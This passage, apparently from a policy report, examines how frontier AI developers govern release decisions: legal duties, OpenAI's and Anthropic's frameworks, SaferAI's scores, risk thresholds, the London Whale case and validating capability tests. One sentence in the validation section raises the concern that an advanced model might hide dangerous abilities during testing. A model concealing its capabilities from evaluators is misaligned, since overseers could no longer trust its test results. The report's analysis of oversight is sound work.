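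These controls exist to keep the accounts accurate. An auditor would test whether a developer recorded revenue from the computer-operating model in the right quarter, but would have no reason to test whether the model asks before deleting a file. The Act also requires audit committees to set up a confidential, anonymous channel for employees' complaints, but only about accounting and auditing. No equivalent certificate exists for model safety. If one did, a chief executive would have to sign a statement that the safeguards in the safety framework were working, and would be personally liable for knowingly signing a false one.

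Of the two main American stock exchanges, only the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires every listed company to have an internal audit function. The function must give management and the audit committee continuing assessments of risk management and internal control. A company may outsource the work, though not to the firm that audits its accounts, and a newly listed company has a year to comply. Nasdaq requires an audit committee. It proposed a similar internal audit rule in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected to the cost.

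Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all list their shares on Nasdaq, whose rules would allow them to operate without internal auditors. Even the NYSE rule does not mention technical risks to the public. An internal audit team could satisfy it by examining payroll, procurement and financial reporting without ever looking at a model. Neither exchange's rules apply to developers whose shares are not publicly traded.

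### Directors' duty of oversight

Many American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company, are incorporated in Delaware, where directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee the business. This duty comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly made illegal payments to doctors. The court held that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing them important information. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors breach this duty if they fail entirely to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

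For years, shareholders almost always lost such cases. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed how a case could get past the first stage. Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholder's complaint, managers had received repeated reports of contamination that never reached the board. The board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring management to report on it.

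Blue Bell replied that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the directors on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough and allowed the case to proceed. Safety was "mission critical" to a company that sold only ice cream, so the board had to make its own effort to monitor food safety. Boeing's directors later faced a similar suit over aircraft safety, which ended in a $237.5 million settlement paid by insurers.

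If a frontier developer's main product is a model that could help someone attack a power grid, a court might well regard model safety as mission critical. Directors would then need a regular way to hear about it, and minutes showing that they had discussed it. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, held that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas. A chief risk officer who consciously ignored serious warnings about a model could therefore be liable too.

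But the duty has serious limits as protection for the public. Shareholders bring these cases on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company rather than to the people its product hurt. Shareholders must show bad faith, so directors who set up a reasonable system and then make a poor decision are usually not liable. Courts also distinguish between breaking the law and taking a bad business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor its exposure to subprime mortgages, because the duty did not make directors liable for misjudging business risk.

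SB 53 matters to boards for more than its $1 million penalty, because Delaware courts treat breaking the law differently from taking a bad business risk. Releasing a dangerous model may be only a bad business risk if no law forbids it. But a large developer that ignores its own published framework now breaks California law, and a board that knows about the breach and does nothing is closer to the conduct that Delaware courts punish.

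### Who may stop a release

None of these instruments gives a named officer the power to halt a model. Under the EU Code, a developer must not proceed if the risk is unacceptable, but the chief executive could judge the risk acceptable over the chief risk officer's objection. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards before deployment, and a process in which the risk team only advises would meet that requirement. The White House accord makes the board committee responsible for seeing that the company fixes problems, but it does not require a launch to be delayed until they are fixed.

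The company also decides how much risk is acceptable, how many days the risk team gets to review a model, and whether directors must hear about an override before the launch or only afterwards. In the earlier example, the company could have removed the risk officer's power to demand more tests the week before the release without breaking any of the laws described here, provided its published framework had never mentioned that power.

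A law could require that somebody outside research and product be able to stop a release. There are reasonable arguments for leaving this open. The National Law Review analysis suggests that a requirement to have effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than detailed rules about how to build a model. Developers also differ in structure, so a legislature could easily give the veto to the wrong person. But this rule would not depend on any particular technology, and each company could still choose who holds the veto.

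The table sets out the main duties and what can happen to a company or director who ignores them.

| Instrument | Function addressed | Main duty | Legal force and maximum penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Board, risk owners, risk function, assurance | Assess and reduce systemic risk; under the Code, assign responsibility for it and fund the work | Act: 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Code: voluntary, no separate penalty | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
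| California SB 53 | Internal governance, compliance, risk staff | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents; provide an anonymous channel | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Compliance and incident reporting | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | External audit | Undergo an annual independent audit | Binding state law | Audits from 2028 |
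| White House accord | Control teams, internal checking team, external auditor, board committee | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Voluntary, no penalty | Milestones on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Senior executives, audit committee, external auditor | Certify and test controls over financial reporting | $5 million and 20 years in prison for wilful false certification | 2002 |
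| NYSE listing rules | Internal audit | Maintain an internal audit function | Loss of listing | Within a year of listing |
| Nasdaq listing rules | Audit committee | Have an audit committee; no internal audit function required | Loss of listing | In force |
| Delaware duty of oversight | Directors and officers | Try in good faith to set up a reporting system and respond to its warnings | Personal liability to the company | *Caremark*, 1996; *Marchand*, 2019 |

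## The offices and committees the companies have built

The law lets each company decide who may stop a release, so the company's own documents have to identify who that is. Anthropic names two people who make that decision. OpenAI's main document for regulators lists many offices that help manage risk but does not name the person who approves a launch. Most other developers' safety frameworks also leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

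### OpenAI

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. It covers the company's duties under California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice. According to OpenAI (2026), its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks. For EU purposes, the new document is only a public summary, so the full version may assign roles that the summary leaves out.

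Before a release, OpenAI's staff test what the model can do and estimate the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group advises on whether that risk is acceptable, and may hear opinions from outside experts. The company then justifies its conclusion in writing, including the foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards.

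This would have helped the invented company whose filter was off for three large customers, because the justification would have recorded that the model was safe only with the filter on. But the framework does not name anyone who must check such conditions after launch, or identify who approves the model. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions.

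OpenAI has a chief compliance officer, whose only power under the framework is to propose changes to it. The heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the general counsel and the Safety Advisory Group can also propose changes. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are needed. At least once a year the company must assess whether the framework is still adequate, and if it finds it has departed from the EU Code, it must write and carry out a plan to fix this. OpenAI also promises ongoing legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk staff follow the framework.

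Two OpenAI boards have oversight roles. The first belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company by appointing all its directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a veto, according to Fortune (2026), but the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't mention one and gives the committee only the task of overseeing material changes to the framework. The second is the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU, and its directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. A parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors, so directors of the Irish subsidiary who objected to a launch would probably be opposing the people who appointed them.

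The framework mentions no internal audit function. OpenAI does use outside assessors for security. It holds an ISO 27001 certificate and undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an independent accountant tests whether security controls worked over a period of months. The framework describes no comparable audit of release decisions. A security auditor could confirm that only authorised employees can access the model's weights without checking whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the right test results.

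### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, its safeguards and the risk that remains. Internal subject experts draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and their criticisms then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.

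The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board, normally receive the report after the two executives have approved it. Both must explicitly approve the report only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to proceed. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models unavoidably pose. The argument has mattered more since February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did.

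Suppose the computer-operating model belonged to a company with these rules, and its Risk Report concluded that criminals could use the model to break into hospital networks. The company's argument would determine who had to approve the report, even though the danger to the hospitals would be the same. If the company argued that a rival's model already gave criminals nearly the same help, the board and the trust would both have to approve the report. If it argued that the benefits to network defenders outweighed the danger, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve it by themselves.

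How often the joint approval applies depends on how "major role" is interpreted. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the trigger as a decision based "partly" on marginal risk. Under the current policy, relying partly on marginal risk only requires Anthropic to publish more about its competitors and its reasoning, and only if it has also found that the risk from the industry as a whole is high. The policy doesn't specify who determines that the role is major, but it leaves judgement calls about interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer may therefore be the one who decides whether a report he or she has approved also needs approval from others.

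Anthropic can release several models between two Risk Reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than those the company has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. But the policy ties the joint approval to the Risk Report and does not explain how it would work for a launch between reports.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has an unusually wide job. The officer proposes changes to the policy, makes sure there are enough resources to carry it out, reviews major contracts, approves development and deployment decisions, and receives reports that the company has broken its own rules. Anthropic provides other recipients for those reports, including a board member for complaints about the officer. The EU Code's model arrangement separates the chief risk officer from research and product, but Anthropic's policy does not require its officer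 to come from outside them.

Anthropic promises two checks on whether it follows the policy. One is a regular internal review, though the policy does not specify who conducts it. The other is a review by an outside organisation about once a year, which covers procedure but not results. The reviewer could confirm that both executives approved a Risk Report on time without checking whether the monitoring it describes catches hackers. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer, according to Anthropic (2026).

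### Anthropic's board, founders and trust

Anthropic described the bodies above its executives in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Nasdaq's rules do not require Anthropic to create an internal audit function.

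The company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust exists to hold the company to that balance. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company and to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Their chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, and they most recently appointed Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, according to Anthropic.

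The trust elects four of the seven directors through a special share. The seven co-founders control another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Public investors can't outvote the trust or the co-founders. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly and has to work through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit notes in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

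The trust's majority may be weaker than it looks. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, one of its four seats carries additional approval requirements, so the trust may need someone else's consent to fill it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also considers the trustees a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, they could judge whether the company had followed a fair process but would struggle to tell whether a test for hacking ability was any good.

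The board has a safety and risk committee, which Sharma says helps oversee the safety and security of models. Its two members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Before each release, an employee group called the Frontier Red Team analyses whether the model could help cyberattackers. Depending on the results, the company may delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use.

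The full board is less independent of management than the committee. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director, so when the board has to approve a Risk Report, he can vote on a decision he has already made as an executive. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to choose nominees, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls so much of its board.

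Outside shareholders can do little if the trust fails. According to Sharma, an investor or group that wants to enforce the trust agreement must hold at least 10 per cent of a defined class of voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Few investors could afford such a stake in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

After the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). During a delay, the company would still have to pay its bills, which include $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within twelve months, most of them for computing, according to The Tech Portal.

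### The two companies in the three lines

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy uses the three lines model, so the table places their offices and committees in it based on the tasks these documents give them.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First line: owns the risk and decides | Approver not named in the framework | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Second line: sets the method, advises and challenges | Safety Advisory Group; chief compliance officer; legal staff | Responsible Scaling Officer; colleagues who criticise draft Risk Reports |
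| Third line: audits the other two | No internal audit function in the framework | No internal audit function in the policy; regular internal review by unnamed staff |
| Outside checks | Security audits; optional expert opinions on models | Yearly review of procedure; external review of some Risk Reports |
| Board and owners | Foundation's Safety and Security Committee; OpenAI Ireland's board | Board and its safety and risk committee; Long-Term Benefit Trust |

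The Responsible Scaling Officer appears in two rows because the policy makes one person responsible for approving deployments and for making sure the company follows its rules. The three lines model permits this only if someone else challenges the officer's decisions. Colleagues can criticise a draft Risk Report, but the officer and the chief executive may approve it anyway.

OpenAI separates advice from approval more clearly, since its Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. The company's legal department is harder to classify because, under Schuett's distinction, it does some first-line work when it determines which updates the framework needs to comply with the law.

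A board or a trust cannot replace the third line. At Anthropic, the directors and trustees receive the Risk Report from the two executives who approved it, along with colleagues' criticisms. If the report overstated how well a safeguard worked and no colleague noticed, the board would need an auditor or outside reviewer to find the mistake. Either company may have internal auditors for its accounts, but neither document gives them any work on models.

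OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have promised the White House that they will have internal teams. These teams could become a real second line of defense, but only if they report to someone outside research and product.

### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, examined the frameworks of twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. These were the companies that had kept a promise made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish one. SaferAI used 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, divided into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

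Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0 to 100 per cent. A framework gets 0 if it does not mention the subject, 25 for partial coverage with few details, 50 for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75 for substantial detail with minor gaps. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

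Microsoft's result shows how the method works. It scored 7 per cent for identifying risks, 13 for analysing them, 28 for treating them and 25 for governance. Its overall score is the average:

(7 + 13 + 28 + 25) / 4 = 18.25, or about 18 per cent.

That is the median for the twelve companies, but Microsoft tied for the lowest score on identifying risks and came third on treating them. A company with those scores may have reasonable safeguards against the risks it has listed but no good way of noticing the ones it has missed.

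The governance score combines six subjects: who makes decisions, who advises and challenges those people, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. One criterion is whether the company has a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, and the median was zero. Microsoft scored 25 per cent because its framework mentions a similar role without describing it in detail, so a reader can't tell whether that person could require more tests of the computer-operating model or would only receive the results.

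The assessment identifies such a role, or one close to it, at only four companies: Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not among them, though they may well have staff who do second-line work. An outsider reading their frameworks cannot tell who leads that work or whether that person answers to the head of research. Internal audit is also hard to find, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on it.

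| Company | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 75% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. It would score 75 per cent on governance, against a median of 20 per cent, a wider gap than in any of the other three groups. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from established industries, while the analysis of AI risk may need methods that are not yet fully developed. That makes the low governance scores harder to excuse, because a developer that may not know how to estimate the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack can still appoint an auditor and publish whom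 the auditor reports to.

The exact scores warrant caution. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, and Campos is also one of the assessors. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came second on governance with 38 per cent. The researchers disclose this work and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check individual judgements. Other raters disagree about some companies. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead because Meta's framework made more explicit commitments.

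The larger limitation is that SaferAI graded documents, not conduct. Microsoft could have a strong risk team that its framework barely mentions, or a weak one that matches its score. A company can also earn credit for a promise it does not keep. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Under the criteria, a company gets credit for promising to hire an outside auditor even if the auditor turns out to be incompetent.

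The scores for the two leading companies are also out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since, changing the conditions for a pause and the powers of the trust. OpenAI's score predates the Frontier Governance Framework, which refers to a chief compliance officer and gives the Irish board its oversight role. The framework might earn OpenAI a few more points for governance but would not help it on internal audit.

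## Deciding in advance how much risk is too much

Most safety frameworks don't state how much risk the company will accept, which is the figure a risk function needs most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve developers below 25 per cent on this. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. If the chief risk officer thinks the remaining risk is severe and the head of product disagrees, such a framework can't settle the argument, and the more senior of the two will probably win.

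### Tolerances, limits and warning indicators

A company can't check daily whether it is within a risk tolerance such as one extra serious cyberattack per century, so it also needs limits on things its staff can count. It sets warning indicators below those limits so that people have time to act. For example, a bank might let a trading desk hold positions worth up to $100 million but require the desk's manager to explain the positions once they reach $80 million.

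The SaferAI researchers who scored the frameworks want developers to set such limits in pairs. A key risk indicator measures a proxy for danger, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. For the computer-operating model, a pair might require the safeguards to block at least 95 per cent of misuse attempts in testing if the model completes more than 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. The developer should be able to show why 95 per cent keeps the risk within its tolerance, and leave a margin in case dangerous abilities appear unexpectedly. If its engineers can't reach 95 per cent, it should pause development or deployment until they can.

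A developer that doesn't state a risk tolerance still implies one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily work out how much risk it accepts or notice when that amount rises.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold concerns only what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that AI companies had begun to set capability thresholds but did not seem to have risk thresholds. Other dangerous industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

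Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries that use two thresholds, a company whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics call that test vague, and some think it makes companies too cautious.

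The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them, but this gives the same result, one expected death, for a certain death and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths. Most people would want a company to treat these differently. Regulators therefore usually set a maximum probability for each of several levels of severity, with a much lower maximum for the worst accidents.

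Capability thresholds are easier to use because a company can test a model's abilities before release. But they mostly capture whether harm is possible, not how likely it is, as Ziosi and colleagues objected. According to Koessler and colleagues, ignoring likelihood can make a threshold stricter than necessary. It can also leave two thresholds at very different levels of risk, so that a company spends heavily to prevent one kind of harm while tolerating a much higher risk of another.

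Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would exceed that level, and base its release decisions mainly on those capabilities. They don't want a risk estimate alone to decide a release, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that criminals make 200 serious attempts a year to shut down a city's hospital network, and that 1 in 10,000 succeeds. If they all had the help of a new model, 3 in 10,000 would succeed. The expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.02 to 0.06 a year, so the model adds

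200 × (3 − 1)/10,000 = 0.04 attacks a year,

or one extra attack every 25 years. The developer has decided in advance that it will accept at most 0.01, or one extra attack per century. It therefore needs safeguards.

The dividing line is a 75 per cent reduction in the added risk. If the safeguards remove 80 per cent, 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008 remains and the release passes, but if they remove 70 per cent, 0.012 remains and it fails.

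Suppose testers try 50 realistic attacks and the safeguards block 40 of them. The measured block rate is 80 per cent, but with so few attacks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 per cent. The testers would need roughly 250 attacks to narrow the margin of error to five percentage points either way. Even then, they would be assuming that their attacks resemble those of real criminals, who can keep trying and tell each other what works.

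The other inputs are no more certain. If criminals make 300 attempts a year instead of 200, safeguards that remove 80 per cent of the added risk leave 0.012, and the release fails. A risk officer who wanted a particular answer could get it by changing an estimate that nobody can refute.

The developer can also work backwards from its risk tolerance to set capability thresholds. Across 200 attempts, a tolerance of 0.01 allows the success rate to rise by 0.5 in 10,000. A model without safeguards would reach that limit when it raised the rate from 1 to 1.5 in 10,000. If safeguards removed 80 per cent of the added risk, the model would reach the limit when it was capable of raising the rate to 3.5 in 10,000 without them.

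Engineers would then look for a test result that corresponds to each level, such as the model breaking into a simulated hospital network without human help. The estimates behind the thresholds are as uncertain as before, but staff have argued about them months before the launch, and the person deciding on the release has a test result to go by.

The developer can use the same calculation to set a warning indicator. If safeguards are 80 per cent effective, the risk reaches the tolerance at 250 attempts a year, so the risk team might ask for a review when it estimates 230 attempts a year.

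### Setting the limit before the result

The estimate of 0.012 might arrive a week before launch, when customers have signed contracts and a rival plans to release its own model the same month. Someone will point out, correctly, that the difference between 0.012 and 0.010 is well within the uncertainty. The same is true of the difference between 0.008 and 0.010, but nobody would propose cancelling a launch because of that.

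Koessler and colleagues list preventing such motivated reasoning as one benefit of a threshold. A threshold also ties the risk estimate to a decision, so the company can't commission a careful risk assessment and then ignore it.

A limit set early may turn out to be wrong because the company knew less when it set it. A sensible rule would let the company revise the limit for future releases but not for the one it is deciding on. If that release can't wait, the company should record that it is making an exception instead of rewriting the limit.

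Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more thorough tests, instead of automatically blocking a release. This suits a risk that is hard to estimate. But managers may come to treat the notification as a formality, so the company should also specify in advance what the board must decide and what happens in the meantime.

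The most serious objection is that a fixed limit gives people a reason to produce a low estimate. If they can't argue about whether an estimate of 0.012 is acceptable, they can still argue that the estimate should have been 0.009. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had many risk limits in 2012, and its experience shows how this can happen.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013), reconstructs the losses. The traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. In the first three months of 2012, they increased the portfolio's face value from $51 billion to $157 billion. Their positions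 were so large that rival traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, one of the JPMorgan traders, the London Whale.

One of the main limits was on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. JPMorgan calculated it at a 95 per cent level, so a value at risk of $95 million meant that the bank expected to lose more than $95 million on about one trading day in twenty. The figure did not measure how much more the bank could lose on those days.

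The investment office's limit was $95 million and the bank-wide limit was $125 million. In January the portfolio pushed both figures over their limits for several days in a row. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. The request for their approval said that the investment office had developed an improved model and expected to start using it by the end of the month.

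The new model cut the office's reported value at risk by about half. The portfolio was no safer, but the traders were now well within their limit and could keep adding to their positions. In April the bank reported that the office's value at risk had averaged $67 million in the first quarter. In May it returned to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

The bank's argument for the change was that the old model overstated the risk, as staff in the investment office believed. But the new model had serious faults. Employees ran it by copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that one spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. This mistake made prices look half as volatile as they were. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, for example, the correct calculation is 10/105,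 or 9.5 per cent, and the faulty one is 10/210, or 4.8 per cent.

Value at risk was one of several warnings. According to the subcommittee, the investment office breached its limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April. One limit capped how much the portfolio could lose if investors' view of companies' creditworthiness changed very slightly. The office exceeded it by 100 per cent in January, 270 per cent in early February and more than 1,000 per cent in mid-April. Risk managers there treated the measure as outdated and did not make the traders reduce their positions.

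Another measure estimated in early March that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The final loss was very close to it, though partly by luck, because the measure estimated an extremely bad outcome rather than the likely one.

The traders kept buying whether executives raised a limit, staff replaced a measure or risk managers disregarded a breach. Calculating value at risk correctly would not alone have prevented the loss, since even the corrected figure was a small fraction of it. The figure described an ordinary bad day, but the traders held so much that they couldn't sell without driving the price down. If a breach had obliged someone to stop the purchases in January, the bank would have had a much smaller portfolio to lose money on.

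### What happens when a rival goes ahead

AI developers have also changed their limits, though in published policies. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026).

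Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the company that had paused would find it harder to do useful safety research. This is a reasonable argument about consequences, but it was also available in 2023, when the company made the promise. The pledge therefore held only until keeping it looked burdensome.

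The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. The reasoning was that the other system would already have made severe harm more likely and limited what OpenAI's own precautions could achieve.

To use the exception, OpenAI had to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are much stricter than a general permission to match competitors, but OpenAI itself decided whether it had met them.

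The reasoning behind both changes depends on what a company counts as its own contribution to the risk. In the hospital example, if a rival has already released an equally capable model with no safeguards, criminals can already succeed 3 times in 10,000. A second unprotected model adds almost nothing, so its developer could report an added risk close to zero. Once the second model is available, the rival could report the same for its own. Each company would be within its tolerance of 0.01 attacks a year, even though the two models together had added 0.04.

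OpenAI's last condition prevents the worst version of this, because two companies can't each have stronger safeguards than the other. But the condition still allows OpenAI to exceed its original limit. If the rival's safeguards removed 60 per cent of the added risk, OpenAI could satisfy the condition with safeguards that removed 70 per cent, even though its model would have failed the earlier test at 0.012.

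The SaferAI researchers make a similar objection to several developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warning that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. They also found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that without a log of changes, outsiders could not easily tell a legitimate revision from a retreat.

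If no company would keep a promise to stop regardless of what others do, publishing the exception is more honest, but it still leaves the public exposed to the total risk. A government could address this by setting the tolerance for all developers together. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds, since setting a threshold means weighing harm to some people against benefits to others.

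Until then, a company that wants the option to relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker could limit the damage by reporting two figures for each release. One would be the risk its model adds to what already exists, and the other the risk it would add if no comparable model were available. The board would then see how much the case for release depended on what rivals had already released. The company could also commit to restoring its old safeguards once the rival improved its own.

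### Checking the measurement

A risk limit is only as useful as the measurements staff compare with it. Banks use mathematical models to estimate risk, and American supervisors expect people who did not build a model to check it. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and known to bankers as SR 11-7, set out how to do this. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who have no stake in the model and enough influence to get it changed.

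The guidance divided validation into three kinds of work. Validators examine whether a model's design and assumptions make sense for its purpose. They monitor whether it continues to work as markets and products change. They also compare its predictions with what happened. Daily losses should exceed a 95 per cent value-at-risk estimate on about 12 or 13 of the 250 trading days in a year. If they exceed it on 30, the model is probably underestimating the risk.

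JPMorgan had a group that reviewed models, and the supervisors had issued their guidance nine months before the investment office changed its value-at-risk model. The group approved the new model despite the manual spreadsheets, on the understanding that the office would fix certain problems later, but the office never finished fixing them.

The equivalent at an AI developer would be a team that validates capability tests. For the hospital network, the team would first check whether the test measures the ability that matters. A model may do well on multiple-choice questions about hacking but fail to break into a network, or the reverse. It may also score badly because its safety training makes it refuse, and the score would then understate what it could do for a criminal who gets around the refusals. The validators would therefore need a version of the model without those refusals, their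 own secret test tasks, and enough computing power to make a serious attempt.

They would also need to repeat the test after release, because better software around a model, such as a program that lets it plan and use more tools, can make it more capable even if the model itself doesn't change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises the further problem that an advanced model might conceal dangerous abilities during a test. Banks don't have this problem with a value-at-risk formula, which works the same way whether or not an examiner is running it.

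Comparing predictions with results is the hardest part to copy. At 0.008 extra attacks a year, a developer would expect to wait 125 years for one, so a decade without an attack would be almost no evidence that the estimate was right. Validators can check smaller predictions instead. If the developer's testers estimated that safeguards block 80 per cent of attempts to bypass them, an outside team could make several hundred new attempts in the first month after release. If the safeguards blocked only 65 per cent, the company would have reason to distrust the original estimate and restrict the model.

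A developer should be especially careful when it replaces a test with one that gives a lower estimate of risk. It may have good reasons for the change, as JPMorgan's investment office thought it had. The developer could run both tests on the same model, show both results to whoever approves the release, and use the higher estimate until the validators have explained the difference.

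## Independence and the authority to stop a release

A company may still release a model when its risk officer has a clear limit and an accurate test result that exceeds it. To prevent this, she needs independence, so that she can object without damaging her own career, and authority, so that her objection changes what the company does instead of becoming an honest memo that everybody ignores. Even an officer with the authority to block a launch may not dare to use it if the head of product sets her bonus.

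### Independence on paper

Outsiders can judge part of an officer's independence from company documents, which may record whom she reports to, who approves her budget, what her pay depends on and who can dismiss her.

A company can protect a risk officer's independence in one way and undermine it in another. Suppose the risk officer for the computer-operating model reports to the chief executive, so the head of research has no say in her performance review. If he allocates the company's chips, he can still leave her team without the computing power to run its own attacks on the model. If her bonus depends on annual revenue, a delayed launch costs her money no matter whom she reports to. And if the chief executive can dismiss her without the board's consent, she may object only when she is certain, even though the most dangerous cases may be uncertain.

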